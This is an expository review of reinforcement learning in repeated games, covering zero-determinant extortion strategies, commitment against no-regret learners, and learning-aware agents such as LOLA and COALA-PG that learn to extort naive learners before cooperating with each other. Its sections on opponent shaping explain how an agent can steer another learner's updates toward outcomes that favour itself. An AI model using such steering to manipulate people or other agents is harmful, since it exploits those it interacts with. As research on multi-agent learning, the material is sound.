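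Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined all sixteen memory-one strategies that use only probabilities of 0 and 1. They let two players take turns learning the best reply to each other, and looked for strategies that are the best reply to themselves after every possible previous round. Three passed the test over a range of discount factors, which measure how much a learner values later rewards:

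- Unconditional defection is always an equilibrium.
- Grim, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever, is an equilibrium if the discount factor is above (T − R)/(T − P).
- Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if the discount factor is above (T − R)/(R − P) and 2R is larger than T + P.

With payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), Grim needs a discount factor above 0.5, but win-stay, lose-shift would need one above 1, which is impossible. Raising R to 3.25 lowers the latter threshold to 0.78 and keeps the game submodular, so cooperative Q-learning equilibria and Fujimoto and Kaneko's exploitative points can exist in the same game.

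Usui and Ueda considered only pairs in which both players use the same strategy, so their result leaves open whether two Q-learners could settle on different ones. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the analysis to players that remember two rounds, but is also limited to symmetric equilibria. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one* (2021) covers all 256 pairings of the sixteen deterministic strategies available to players that remember one round, and finds no equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma in which the players use different strategies. This rules out exploitation between different deterministic strategies at equilibrium, but not exploitation that relies on intermediate probabilities of cooperating.

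Simulations of two separate Q-learners suggest the same. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents that each have their own table of estimated values and see both players' last moves. When the agents updated their estimates slowly and placed enough weight on future rewards, both learned to act like win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated most of the time. Otherwise, they became more tolerant of each other's defections, cooperation broke down, and both ended up always defecting. Exploitation in Fujimoto and Kaneko's second trajectory also begins with tolerance of defection, but in Ding and colleagues' agents this tolerance gave way to mutual defection instead of becoming a lasting role.

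Experiments with deep networks have been less informative on this point. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that deep Q-learning agents can reach cooperation much as simpler Q-learners do. But both players in its self-play setting use the same learned values, so they cannot develop different strategies. Its experiments also use the shared-pool payoffs, where greed and fear are equal. Much earlier, Sandholm and Crites saw exploitation emerge at some stage between learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but as Fujimoto and Kaneko point out, that work did not establish whether the exploitation was stable or temporary.

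## View two: an agent that anticipates learning takes the larger share

Exploitation is easier when only one agent is a naive learner. The other agent can choose a strategy under which it gains more than the naive learner from every change that raises the naive learner's payoff, and keep to that strategy while the naive learner adapts. In the second view, unequal outcomes come from this difference between the agents, and the starting strategies matter much less.

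### Forcing a ratio between two payoffs

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player with a memory-one strategy can force a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs:

X's payoff − κ = χ × (Y's payoff − κ)

Here κ is a baseline payoff and χ is the slope. Y's behaviour determines where on the line the two payoffs fall, but nothing Y does can move them off it. Mirani and McAvoy write X's four probabilities of cooperating as

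p(CC) = 1 − σ(χ − 1)(R − κ)

p(CD) = 1 − σ[(κ − S) + χ(T − κ)]

p(DC) = σ[(T − κ) + χ(κ − S)]

p(DD) = σ(χ − 1)(κ − P)

The scale factor σ controls how readily X changes its action. It does not affect the relation, but it must be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. Strategies of this form are called zero-determinant strategies because Press and Dyson found them by looking for cases where a certain determinant is zero.

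In a prisoner's dilemma, the baseline can lie anywhere from P to R. An extortionate strategy has its baseline at P and a slope χ above one, so X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's. With the baseline at R, the strategy is generous, and X bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. A slope of one, as in tit-for-tat, gives both players the same payoff.

With the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), a slope of 3 and a scale factor of 1/26, the formulas give the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The next table shows why this strategy fixes the ratio.

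| Last round (X, Y) | X's gain over P | Y's gain over P | X's gain minus 3 × Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the long run, X must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. X stops cooperating with probability 4/26 after CC and 13/26 after CD, and starts again with probability 7/26 after DC. The long-run frequencies of the outcomes therefore satisfy

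4·f(CC) + 13·f(CD) = 7·f(DC)

These are the numbers in the fourth column, so the column's average is zero. X's average gain is therefore exactly three times Y's.

Y cannot avoid this relation by remembering more rounds or by changing its strategy quickly. Press and Dyson prove that, against a fixed memory-one player, any such behaviour gives the same result as some memory-one strategy, and the relation holds for every memory-one strategy.

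### Why the opponent still cooperates

Y receives a quarter of whatever the two players gain together over mutual defection. Y can't change that fraction, so it can only try to make the total larger by cooperating. The table shows what happens if Y cooperates at a constant rate, whatever X does.

| Y's cooperation rate | X's cooperation rate | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
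| 1/3 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 1.36 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 3.73 | 1.91 |

When Y always cooperates, X earns 41/11 and Y earns 21/11. Mutual cooperation would give Y 3, but Y has no strategy that can produce that outcome against this X.

X, the extortioner, also holds back, giving up 1.27 in payoff per round to keep cooperation worthwhile for Y. A naive learner in X's position would switch to constant defection, and Y would soon stop cooperating.

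A higher slope gives X more but makes cooperation less attractive to Y. With the standard payoffs, Press and Dyson's formulas for a fully cooperating opponent give these results:

| Slope | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

No commitment could earn X more than 4.33 from an opponent that protects itself, because Y can always secure 1 by defecting. Near this limit, Y gains almost nothing from cooperating. At a slope of 100, full cooperation raises Y's payoff by only about 0.03, a gain that a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss.

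If taking turns earns less than mutual cooperation, X can earn at most R + (T − R)(R − P)/(R − S). This maximum rises with temptation, but extortion does not require greed to outweigh fear. In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, where the first view predicts no lasting exploitation, an extortioner with a slope of 3 earns 1.29 against an opponent that always cooperates, and the opponent earns 0.43. Each would earn 1 from mutual cooperation. Exploitation is therefore possible once one player commits, even with payoffs that lead most pairs of naive learners to mutual defection.

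X can also fix Y's payoff at any level between P and R. With the standard payoffs, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives Y an average of 2 whatever Y does. In an early description of opponent shaping, Press and Dyson point out that X could slowly raise or lower this level depending on how Y behaves, and so reward Y for any behaviour X likes.

### Whether a learner finds its way to cooperation

Y might not learn to cooperate fully, even though that is its best reply, because a learner that improves its payoff in small steps could stop at a local maximum. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortioner that had a slope of 5 and a learner that followed its payoff gradient. They tried ten versions of the learner, which differed in how easily each of its four probabilities could change. All ten reached full cooperation, as did many more runs, so X earned 3.94 and Y earned 1.59.

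Suppose Y always defects against X, the slope-3 extortioner, but cooperates once by chance before returning to defection. Cooperating lowers Y's payoff by 1 in that round. X cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26 and, each time it cooperates while Y defects, cooperates again with probability 1/2. On average, X therefore cooperates for 7/13 of a round in response. Each round of X's cooperation raises Y's payoff by 4, so Y loses 1 but gains an average of 2.15, and the gradient at constant defection points towards cooperation.

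Chen and Zinger (2014) proved in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that the learner cannot get stuck if T + S lies between 2P and 2R. Their theorem covers every zero-determinant strategy with a positive slope, whether extortionate, fair or generous. It applies to any smooth path along which Y's payoff keeps rising, provided that Y neither stops while it could still improve nor slows down indefinitely. Every such path ends with Y cooperating in every round, and both players then earn the most that X's strategy allows.

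Chen and Zinger take the derivative of Y's payoff with respect to each of its four probabilities of cooperating and show that each derivative splits into simple factors. Each factor is linear in each of Y's other three probabilities, so its smallest and largest values occur when all three are 0 or 1, which leaves eight cases to check. In all of them, the factors' signs combine so that more cooperation never lowers Y's payoff. The payoff landscape therefore has no false peaks, and X does not need to know which uphill path Y will take.

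Y can end up always cooperating even if its final strategy would not cooperate in every situation. For example, if Y always cooperates after its own cooperation, it no longer defects, so its probabilities of cooperating after its own defection stop mattering. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) finds that the opponent is still led to unconditional cooperation when it values future payoffs less than present ones.

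Chen and Fu note in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies* (2022) that human players often do not follow such a path. The theorem applies to a learner that cares only about its own payoff and treats X's strategy as fixed.

### Payoffs that leave the learner stuck

The condition on T + S is necessary. Mirani and McAvoy found learners that stop at poor local peaks on both sides of the range.

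With payoffs (5, 4, 3, 0), T + S = 5 is less than 2P = 6. Suppose X plays the fair strategy (1, 0.85, 0.15, 0) and Y always defects. If Y cooperates once, it loses 3 and gets back, on average, one round of X's cooperation, which is worth only 2. Small steps towards cooperation therefore lower Y's payoff, so Y keeps defecting and earns 3, although cooperating throughout would earn it 4.

Above the range, taking turns earns more than mutual cooperation. With payoffs (7, 2, 0, −1), two players who alternate can average 3 each. Against the fair strategy (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0), Y's best payoff is 2.79, which it gets mainly by alternating. But if Y learns to cooperate after every round of mutual cooperation, both players can settle into constant cooperation and earn 2 each. Y's other three probabilities then no longer affect its payoff, so it has no gradient to follow. Of 100,000 starting strategies,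 84,247 reached 2.79, and the rest stopped at 2.67 or 2.

These two examples use fair strategies, but Mirani and McAvoy also tested 100 strategies with slopes from 1 to 20 in each of three games. They started 100 learners against each strategy.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Position of T + S | Strategies with more than one endpoint | Average share of learners at the worse endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
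| (7, 2, 0, −1) | above 2R | 71 | about 8 per cent |
| (9, 3, 0, −1) | above 2R | 78 | about 15 per cent |
| (5, 4, 3, 0) | below 2P | 100 | about 15 per cent |

The averages in the last column cover only the strategies with more than one endpoint. The best endpoint was always the most common, so payoffs outside the range make exploitation less reliable but still possible. Very high temptation increases what an exploiter can take, but once T + S exceeds 2R, the exploiter can no longer be sure that the learner will reach the intended outcome.

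Giving up the exact zero-determinant form is riskier for X. With the standard payoffs, Mirani and McAvoy tested an X that plays (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), which cooperates almost only after mutual cooperation. Y's best reply is full cooperation, which earns Y 2.57 and X 3.29. About 61 per cent of learners instead ended in constant defection, where Y earned 1.06 and X earned 0.99.

When Mirani and McAvoy made the learner, Y, sometimes take the opposite of its chosen action, every run in their tests eventually reached the best endpoint, though some learners first spent a long time near the poor outcome. These mistakes keep all four probabilities in use, so the learner continues to get information about each of them.

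### Commitment against learners with low regret

Many learning algorithms choose among a fixed list of actions, rather than following a gradient through a space of memory-one strategies, and come with a guarantee about regret. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the other player's actual moves. A no-regret algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

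In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much a player can earn from a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a player can secure by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player best-respond. They prove that a player who commits to a strategy can get as close as they like to this value against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better and sometimes worse than an alternative.

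The committed player plays a slightly adjusted Stackelberg strategy in every round. The learner may be indifferent between the intended reply and another action, so the player mixes in a small share of a different strategy that makes the intended reply strictly better. Each time the learner plays another action, its regret then grows by at least a fixed amount. Since total regret grows slowly, such rounds must become rare. The argument does not depend on how the learner's algorithm works.

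A game of chicken with payoffs (4, 3, 0, 1) shows the result. X goes straight in every round. If Y swerves, X earns 4 and Y earns 1. If Y also goes straight, they crash and both earn 0, so each crash adds 1 to Y's regret. If Y's algorithm keeps its regret below 100 over 10,000 rounds, they crash at most 100 times. X then averages at least 3.96, and Y averages between 0.99 and 1. A player that commits can choose its role, which would otherwise depend on chance and the starting strategies.

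The Stackelberg argument does not always lead to exploitation, as a comparison of three games shows. The stag hunt has the payoffs given earlier.

| Game | X commits to | Y learns to | X's and Y's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, (4, 3, 0, 1) | going straight | swerve | 4 and 1 |
| Stag hunt | hunting the stag | hunt the stag | 4 and 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, (5, 3, 1, 0) | defecting | defect | 1 and 1 |

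The prisoner's dilemma result is consistent with Press and Dyson because the learners are different. A learner's regret depends on the moves X actually made, not on how X would have responded to other choices. With the standard payoffs, defecting against any fixed list of moves earns at least 1 more per round than cooperating. A no-regret learner choosing between C and D will therefore defect in nearly every round, even against an extortioner, and both players will end up with about 1 per round. To give in to extortion, a learner has to measure how its strategy affects X's later moves. It could do this by treating whole strategies as its actions and trying each for a long block of rounds.

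### Taking more than the Stackelberg value

Against some no-regret learners, a player can do even better by changing its strategy at the right time. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which almost always choose an action with the highest or nearly the highest total payoff so far. Several popular algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which chooses actions more often the more they have earned.

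In their example, the learner, Y, has three actions. Each cell in this version lists X's payoff first, and 0.01 stands for a small positive number.

| | Y: Left | Y: Middle | Y: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| X: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

X can earn no more than 0 by committing. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, Y's best reply is Middle, and X loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom less often, X averages no more than 0 even when Y plays Right.

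Suppose instead that X plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Y learns to play Left in the first half. At the halfway point, the totals for Y's three actions are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When X switches to Bottom, Left's total soon falls below zero and Y changes to Right. Middle would now be Y's best reply, but its total needs another 500 rounds to get back to zero. X earns 2 per round for almost all of the second half, and nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

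Y ends with almost no regret, because it has earned about 0 in total and no single action, played throughout, would have earned more. Its mistake shows up only under a stricter measure called swap regret, which compares Y's earnings with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned Y almost 500 more.

A learner Y with low swap regret cannot lose more than the Stackelberg argument implies. If we group the rounds by Y's action and Y has no swap regret, its action in each group must be a best reply to X's average behaviour in that group. X could have earned the same average payoff by committing to that behaviour, so the payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value. This holds for every group, so over the whole game X can do no better than play a fixed strategy.

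Deng and colleagues prove that low regret implies low swap regret when the learner has only two actions. Changing strategy therefore gains nothing against a no-regret learner that chooses only between cooperating and defecting. It becomes useful in games where the learner has more actions, because an action's record can stay poor long after circumstances have changed.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, calculated the most that an opponent could gain against any no-regret learner in a given game. They also constructed a no-regret algorithm against which a suitable opponent gains this maximum. In some games, an opponent gains less against mean-based learners, because reaching the maximum would require the learner to play actions that are always worse than an alternative, and mean-based learners almost never play such actions.

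Brown and colleagues also asked when a player facing a no-swap-regret learner should stop learning and commit. When two such learners play each other, at least one can gain by committing unless their joint behaviour already gives each of them its Stackelberg value. In the chicken example, that value is 4 for each player, but their payoffs never add up to more than 6, so at least one learner could always earn more by committing to going straight. If both commit, they crash in every round and earn 0.

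### What the exploiter has to know

Commitment raises a player's payoff only if the other player adapts to it. Press and Dyson's result predicts a high payoff for an extortioner only against an opponent that keeps improving its own payoff. Against a constant defector, an extortioner earns P, the payoff for mutual defection. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) report a tournament of 204 strategies with the standard payoffs in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. An extortionate strategy with a slope of 2 won 85 per cent of its matches but spent about 65 per cent of rounds in mutual defection and ranked 200th on average score.

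Inferring another player's strategy takes time. Knight and colleagues estimate a player's four probabilities from its record of play and measure how far those estimates are from the nearest extortionate strategy. In one match, the true strategy was (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), but the estimate after 20 rounds was (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0). The same method could help an opponent recognise an extortioner.

The exploiter must also change more slowly than the learner, or not at all. Press and Dyson remark that a player facing an opponent that only optimises can set its extortionate strategy and leave it unchanged. If the exploiter does adjust its strategy as the learner adapts, it must first observe the learner's average behaviour over many rounds. If it changes too early, each player responds to behaviour that the other has already abandoned.

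Learning slowly is not enough to secure the larger share. It did not change the stable exploitative points in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model, because the slower player still followed its own immediate gradient. A committed exploiter instead chooses its strategy by what it will earn after the other player has adapted. In the extortion example, it keeps cooperating in 64 per cent of rounds even though defecting would earn more against Y's current strategy.

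Press and Dyson add that if Y believes X might revise its strategy, Y can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, though this lowers both players' scores. Refusing can't work if X's strategy is actually fixed. They compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

### Steering a learner whose payoffs are unknown

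All these arguments assume that X knows what Y wants. In chicken, going straight works because Y prefers swerving to crashing. If Y had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, it would keep going straight, and X's commitment would leave X with P. An exploiter that knows only its own payoffs must infer the other agent's payoffs from that agent's behaviour.

One way for X to find out how the learner replies is to hold a strategy fixed until the learner settles on a reply, record it, and repeat with other strategies. Brown and colleagues show that this can be fast or extremely slow, depending on the learner. If the learner's regret is low over every stretch of the game, it responds quickly to changes, and the number of rounds needed grows moderately with the number of tests. A mean-based learner weighs every round since the first. To see its true reply to a new strategy, X may have to play that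 strategy long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds, so each test can take several times as long as the one before. In one family of games, Brown and colleagues prove that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. A mean-based learner's long memory therefore makes it harder for an uninformed exploiter to understand, even though the same memory lets an informed exploiter take more than the Stackelberg value.

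Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that no algorithm lets X reach its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in Y's payoffs, which X cannot see. Whatever algorithm X uses, some no-regret algorithm for Y keeps X below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the games. Y's guarantee applies only to all the rounds taken together, so Y can make some poor replies to prevent X from working out which game it is in. The faster methods of Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a learner whose regret also stays low over shorter periods.

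Steering becomes possible again if X knows what kind of update rule Y uses. X then needs to learn only which of Y's actions is the best reply to each strategy X might play, not Y's exact payoffs. Zhang and colleagues propose that X explore first and then commit to a strategy. Suppose each agent has two actions, and Y always moves towards the action that would have earned more against X's last strategy. X can play each action half the time, see which way Y moves, and then keep testing the middle of the remaining range. If Y's best reply changes at some point in the range, ten such tests locate that point to within a thousandth.

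X should commit a safety margin away from the point where Y's reply changes, because at that point Y is indifferent and loses nothing by choosing the action X does not want. A wide margin lowers X's payoff in every round, but with a narrow one Y loses so little from each mistake that a no-regret learner can make many of them. If Y's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, the margin that best balances these two losses leaves X with a total loss that grows as T to the power 3/4. X's average loss per round therefore shrinks to zero.

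Zhang and colleagues also give a method that X can use against a learner with any number of actions, if the learner uses mirror ascent, a general form of gradient learning, with known step sizes. X plays each of its actions in turn and uses the change in Y's strategy to infer the payoffs that caused it. Y can hide those payoffs by adding random noise to its updates, but X can average the noise out by repeating each action, which makes the exploration phase longer.

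## View three: exploitation gives way to cooperation when both sides attempt it

In the third view, exploitation can lead to cooperation because an extortioner has to reward its opponent for cooperating. A learner that gains nothing by cooperating soon stops. An agent that learns to extort naive learners therefore moves away from pure defection. If two such agents meet and keep learning, each can raise its own reward by cooperating more.

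Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, partly to solve the older puzzle of why LOLA agents cooperate. A LOLA agent seeks only its own reward, but accounts for the opponent's next update when it adjusts its policy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the LOLA researchers were surprised when these agents learned tit-for-tat instead of constant defection.

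### When two extortioners keep learning

Two extortioners with fixed strategies gain nothing over mutual defection. If X's gain is three times Y's, and Y's is three times X's, both gains must be zero. The two can start cooperating only if they continue to learn.

Meulemans and colleagues use the payoffs (2, 1, 0, −1), a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. In this game, the reactive strategy (5/7, 0) is extortionate with a slope of 3. Its reciprocity is 5/7, well above the ratio of cost to benefit, 1/2, at which a learner starts to gain from cooperating more. Two players that both use this strategy therefore give each other a reason to cooperate. If both follow their immediate payoff gradients, Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas for reactive strategies give this path:

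| Chance of cooperating after cooperation | Chance of cooperating after defection | Each player's cooperation rate and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

Both players start out always defecting, so only their response to defection affects their payoffs. Their probability of cooperating after a defection therefore rises first. Reciprocity falls to about 0.60 but stays above 1/2, so both players keep becoming more cooperative until they cooperate in every round.

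Harsher extortioners can stop short of full cooperation. Two players that start with (0.6, 0), a slope of 7, reach a reciprocity of 1/2 when each cooperates in only 24 per cent of rounds, and neither then gains by changing. In this simplified model with identical players, the highest slope that leads to full cooperation is about 4.6.

### How an agent learns to extort

A naive learner adjusts its policy θ to raise V(θ, φ), its expected reward against the opponent's current policy φ. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a longer horizon. They maximise their total reward over a series of games, and the opponent updates its policy after each game:

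V(θ, φ₀) + V(θ, φ₁) + … + V(θ, φ_M)

Here φ₀ is the opponent's first policy and φ_M is its policy after M updates. Every later policy depends on θ, because the opponent learned it by playing against θ. The agent can therefore gain by accepting a lower reward now if this leads the opponent to learn a policy that gives the agent more reward later.

Meulemans and colleagues found that a learning-aware agent that always defects can do better by raising its probability of cooperating after a round in which it defected and the learner cooperated. Each time the agent cooperates in this situation, it lowers its own payoff by 1. But the learner then loses less by cooperating, so its cooperation declines more slowly, or increases if the agent responds this way often enough. Each additional round in which the learner cooperates raises the agent's payoff by 2. A naive learner's gradient includes the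 loss but not this gain.

With exact gradients, agents that started from pure defection learned to push naive learners into unfair cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the formula for extortionate strategies to the policies from 64 training runs. It fit these policies well, but not 64 random policies used for comparison. The researchers didn't expect a perfect match, because the agents maximised their reward over the learner's whole adaptation, whereas the theory of extortion concerns the payoffs at the end.

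A naive learner can also be led to cooperate outside the prisoner's dilemma. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) simulates firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. When one firm used a fixed strategy that controlled the relation between the two payoffs, an opponent that kept improving its own payoff ended up choosing the cooperative action.

### Giving credit for changes in the opponent

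Most agents can't calculate exact gradients and have to estimate them from games they play. This is difficult because naive learners typically update their policies from a batch of games. In a batch of 16 games, an agent's actions in one game have only about a sixteenth of the influence on the learner's next update.

Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), adjusts for this. It credits each action with two amounts:

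- the agent's remaining reward in the current game, divided by the number of games in the batch
- the agent's reward in all later games, averaged over the batch

It then adds up the gradients for all the games. An earlier method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), doesn't divide the current reward this way. With a batch of 16, it gives the current game 16 times too much weight, so the benefit of influencing the opponent has almost no effect on the calculation.

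Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks on series of 20 ten-round games. Three quarters of the opponents were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents, but the networks were not told which kind they faced. Networks trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same networks trained with the M-FOS rule ended in mutual defection.

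In a separate experiment with only naive opponents, COALA-PG agents kept defection low in the early games and exploited these opponents' cooperation towards the end of the series, when less learning remained to influence.

### Why the population has to be mixed

Meulemans and colleagues first trained agents to extort naive learners, then trained these agents against each other, and the extortionate policies became cooperative. In the second stage, neither agent could observe the other's updates during a series of games, so each followed its immediate gradient, like the players in the table. Extortionate policies led to cooperation because such a policy makes the other agent's immediate gradient point towards cooperation.

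Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other from the start did not escape mutual defection, but populations that also included naive learners reached cooperation. Training with naive learners gave the agents an incentive to develop reciprocity, and training with other learning-aware agents made them less extortionate. The results were consistent across 32 random seeds.

Even agents that initially cooperated only 1 per cent of the time learned to cooperate in the mixed population. They quickly learned to reward naive learners, but their opening moves took longer to change, because extortion does not require an agent to cooperate first. Once they had stopped defecting unconditionally, opening more cooperatively brought them higher rewards in games with each other, and mutual cooperation followed abruptly.

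Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in this population either. Agents that started with it still cooperated fully with each other, but they moved to a slightly different strategy that changed naive learners' behaviour faster.

The same two pressures explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates naive updates to its opponent, starting from the opponent's actual policy. After only a few updates, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, so the agent learns both to extort and to respond to extortion. After 20 updates, the simulated opponent has become an ordinary naive learner. Pairs of LOLA agents that simulated 20 updates earned little because each kept trying to extort the other, but their policies did extort a new naive learner. Adding the immediate gradient back into the update improved the agents' rewards.

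### Adaptation within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate naive learners. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move using the whole history of the game. Such a network can change its behaviour during a game while its parameters stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. This adaptation makes it vulnerable to extortion in the same way as a naive learner, but within a single game.

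The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, (2, 1, 0, −1). Half of their games were against another learning agent and half were against a memory-one player whose four response probabilities and opening move were drawn at random. The agents had to work out from their opponent's moves what kind of player it was.

This inference is valuable when opponents are random. On average, random opponents cooperate equally often with a player that always cooperates and one that always defects, so an agent that ignored its opponent's behaviour would earn 1 more per round by always defecting than by always cooperating. Cooperating earns more only against opponents that reward it.

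Weis and colleagues tested two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, adjusts an agent's policy to increase its own reward. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and raises the probability of actions with higher predicted rewards. It then retrains the network on the games it has played.

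They examined the mechanism in three stages, starting with PPI agents:

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the first agent's adaptation to draw it into unfair cooperation.
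3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Each agent's behaviour made the other more cooperative during a game, and their parameter updates then reinforced the change across games.

Training in the full mixed pool combines these stages. Partway through, agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later on. They mostly defected against random players whose strategies did not resemble tit-for-tat. Weis and colleagues report that, over ten random seeds, both PPI and A2C agents cooperated with other learning agents by the end of training.

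The three-stage experiment was less reliable with A2C. Over five random initialisations, pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also tuned the training settings for each A2C experiment, so the results do not show how often cooperation would emerge without this tuning.

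VentureBeat described the method as training a language-model agent, but the experiments used small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units. Meulemans, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the dynamics with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The paper does not test this on language models.

### Two changes that restore defection

Weis and colleagues repeated the mixed-pool experiment with two changes, each of which led to mutual defection.

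In one version, agents were told at the start of each game whether their opponent was another learner and, if not, which memory-one strategy it used. An agent with this information can use a separate policy against other learners. It no longer has to adapt to their behaviour, so they have less opportunity to influence it.

The other version removed the memory-one players, so the learning agents trained only against each other and no longer had a reason to develop general in-context adaptation. PPI's initial training data also changed, from games between random memory-one players to random actions. Either change could have caused PPI to end in defection, but A2C also ended in defection and had no such initial training.

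Both results support the proposed mechanism and show how much it depends on the training conditions. Developers who tell each agent which other agent it is facing, or train two agents only against each other, would remove the pressure that led to cooperation here.

The varied learning rates in Wolfe and Plotkin's population create pressure similar to that from extortion, although no agent there extorts others or anticipates their learning. All the agents first become unforgiving, but slow learners keep their high reciprocity through this period, and the others then gain by cooperating with them. In both cases, cooperation grows because enough opponents have reciprocity above the ratio of cost to benefit.

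### Equality among exploiters

If both agents cooperate in every round of a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs are equal. If either sometimes defects, their payoffs could differ even when their average reward is high.

Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent against each other and against naive learners. When the two played each other, the COALA-PG agent earned an average of 0.850 per round and the M-FOS agent 0.853. Given the game's payoffs, each must have cooperated in about 85 per cent of rounds, even though M-FOS agents defect when they train only with each other and naive learners.

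Equality is harder to achieve in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two agents collect apples beside a river. Dirt builds up in the river, and no apples grow when there are three or more patches. Either agent can clean the river, but both can pick the apples, so each would prefer the other to clean. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for five steps.

COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more equally and zapped each other less than agents trained by the earlier methods did. With naive learners, they left more of the cleaning to their partners. Though exploited, the naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there was less zapping and more food.

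Under the third view, exploitation can therefore persist in a mixed population. Agents that can extort each other learn to cooperate, but they continue to extort agents that can't extort them back.

### When only one side can extort

In Weis and colleagues' second stage, the frozen agent adapts during each game but cannot learn to resist from one game to the next. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen opponent, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The PPI extortioner earned only about 0.9, less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C found a better way to exploit its opponent.

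Two agents that each anticipate their opponent's learning can still be unequal if one has a longer horizon. Meulemans and colleagues did not train COALA-PG against LOLA because they expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA. A LOLA agent updates its policy during the series of games that a COALA-PG agent observes, but COALA-PG updates only after the series ends. The COALA-PG agent could therefore learn how LOLA responds, while the LOLA agent would have no information about how COALA-PG learns. Mutual extortion can produce cooperation only if each agent can influence the other's learning.

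### Payoffs that could lead elsewhere

Both papers use a donation game, where the first view predicts that exploitation between gradient learners won't last. Their experiments therefore can't show whether two extortioners would reach equal cooperation in a game where unequal roles are stable.

A submodular game, where greed exceeds fear, would be a harder test of this view. Once two learning-aware agents face each other, each follows its immediate gradient, as Fujimoto and Kaneko's players do. Two former extortioners could therefore settle into unequal roles, as some of those players did. Continued training against naive learners might prevent this, but neither paper tests whether it does.

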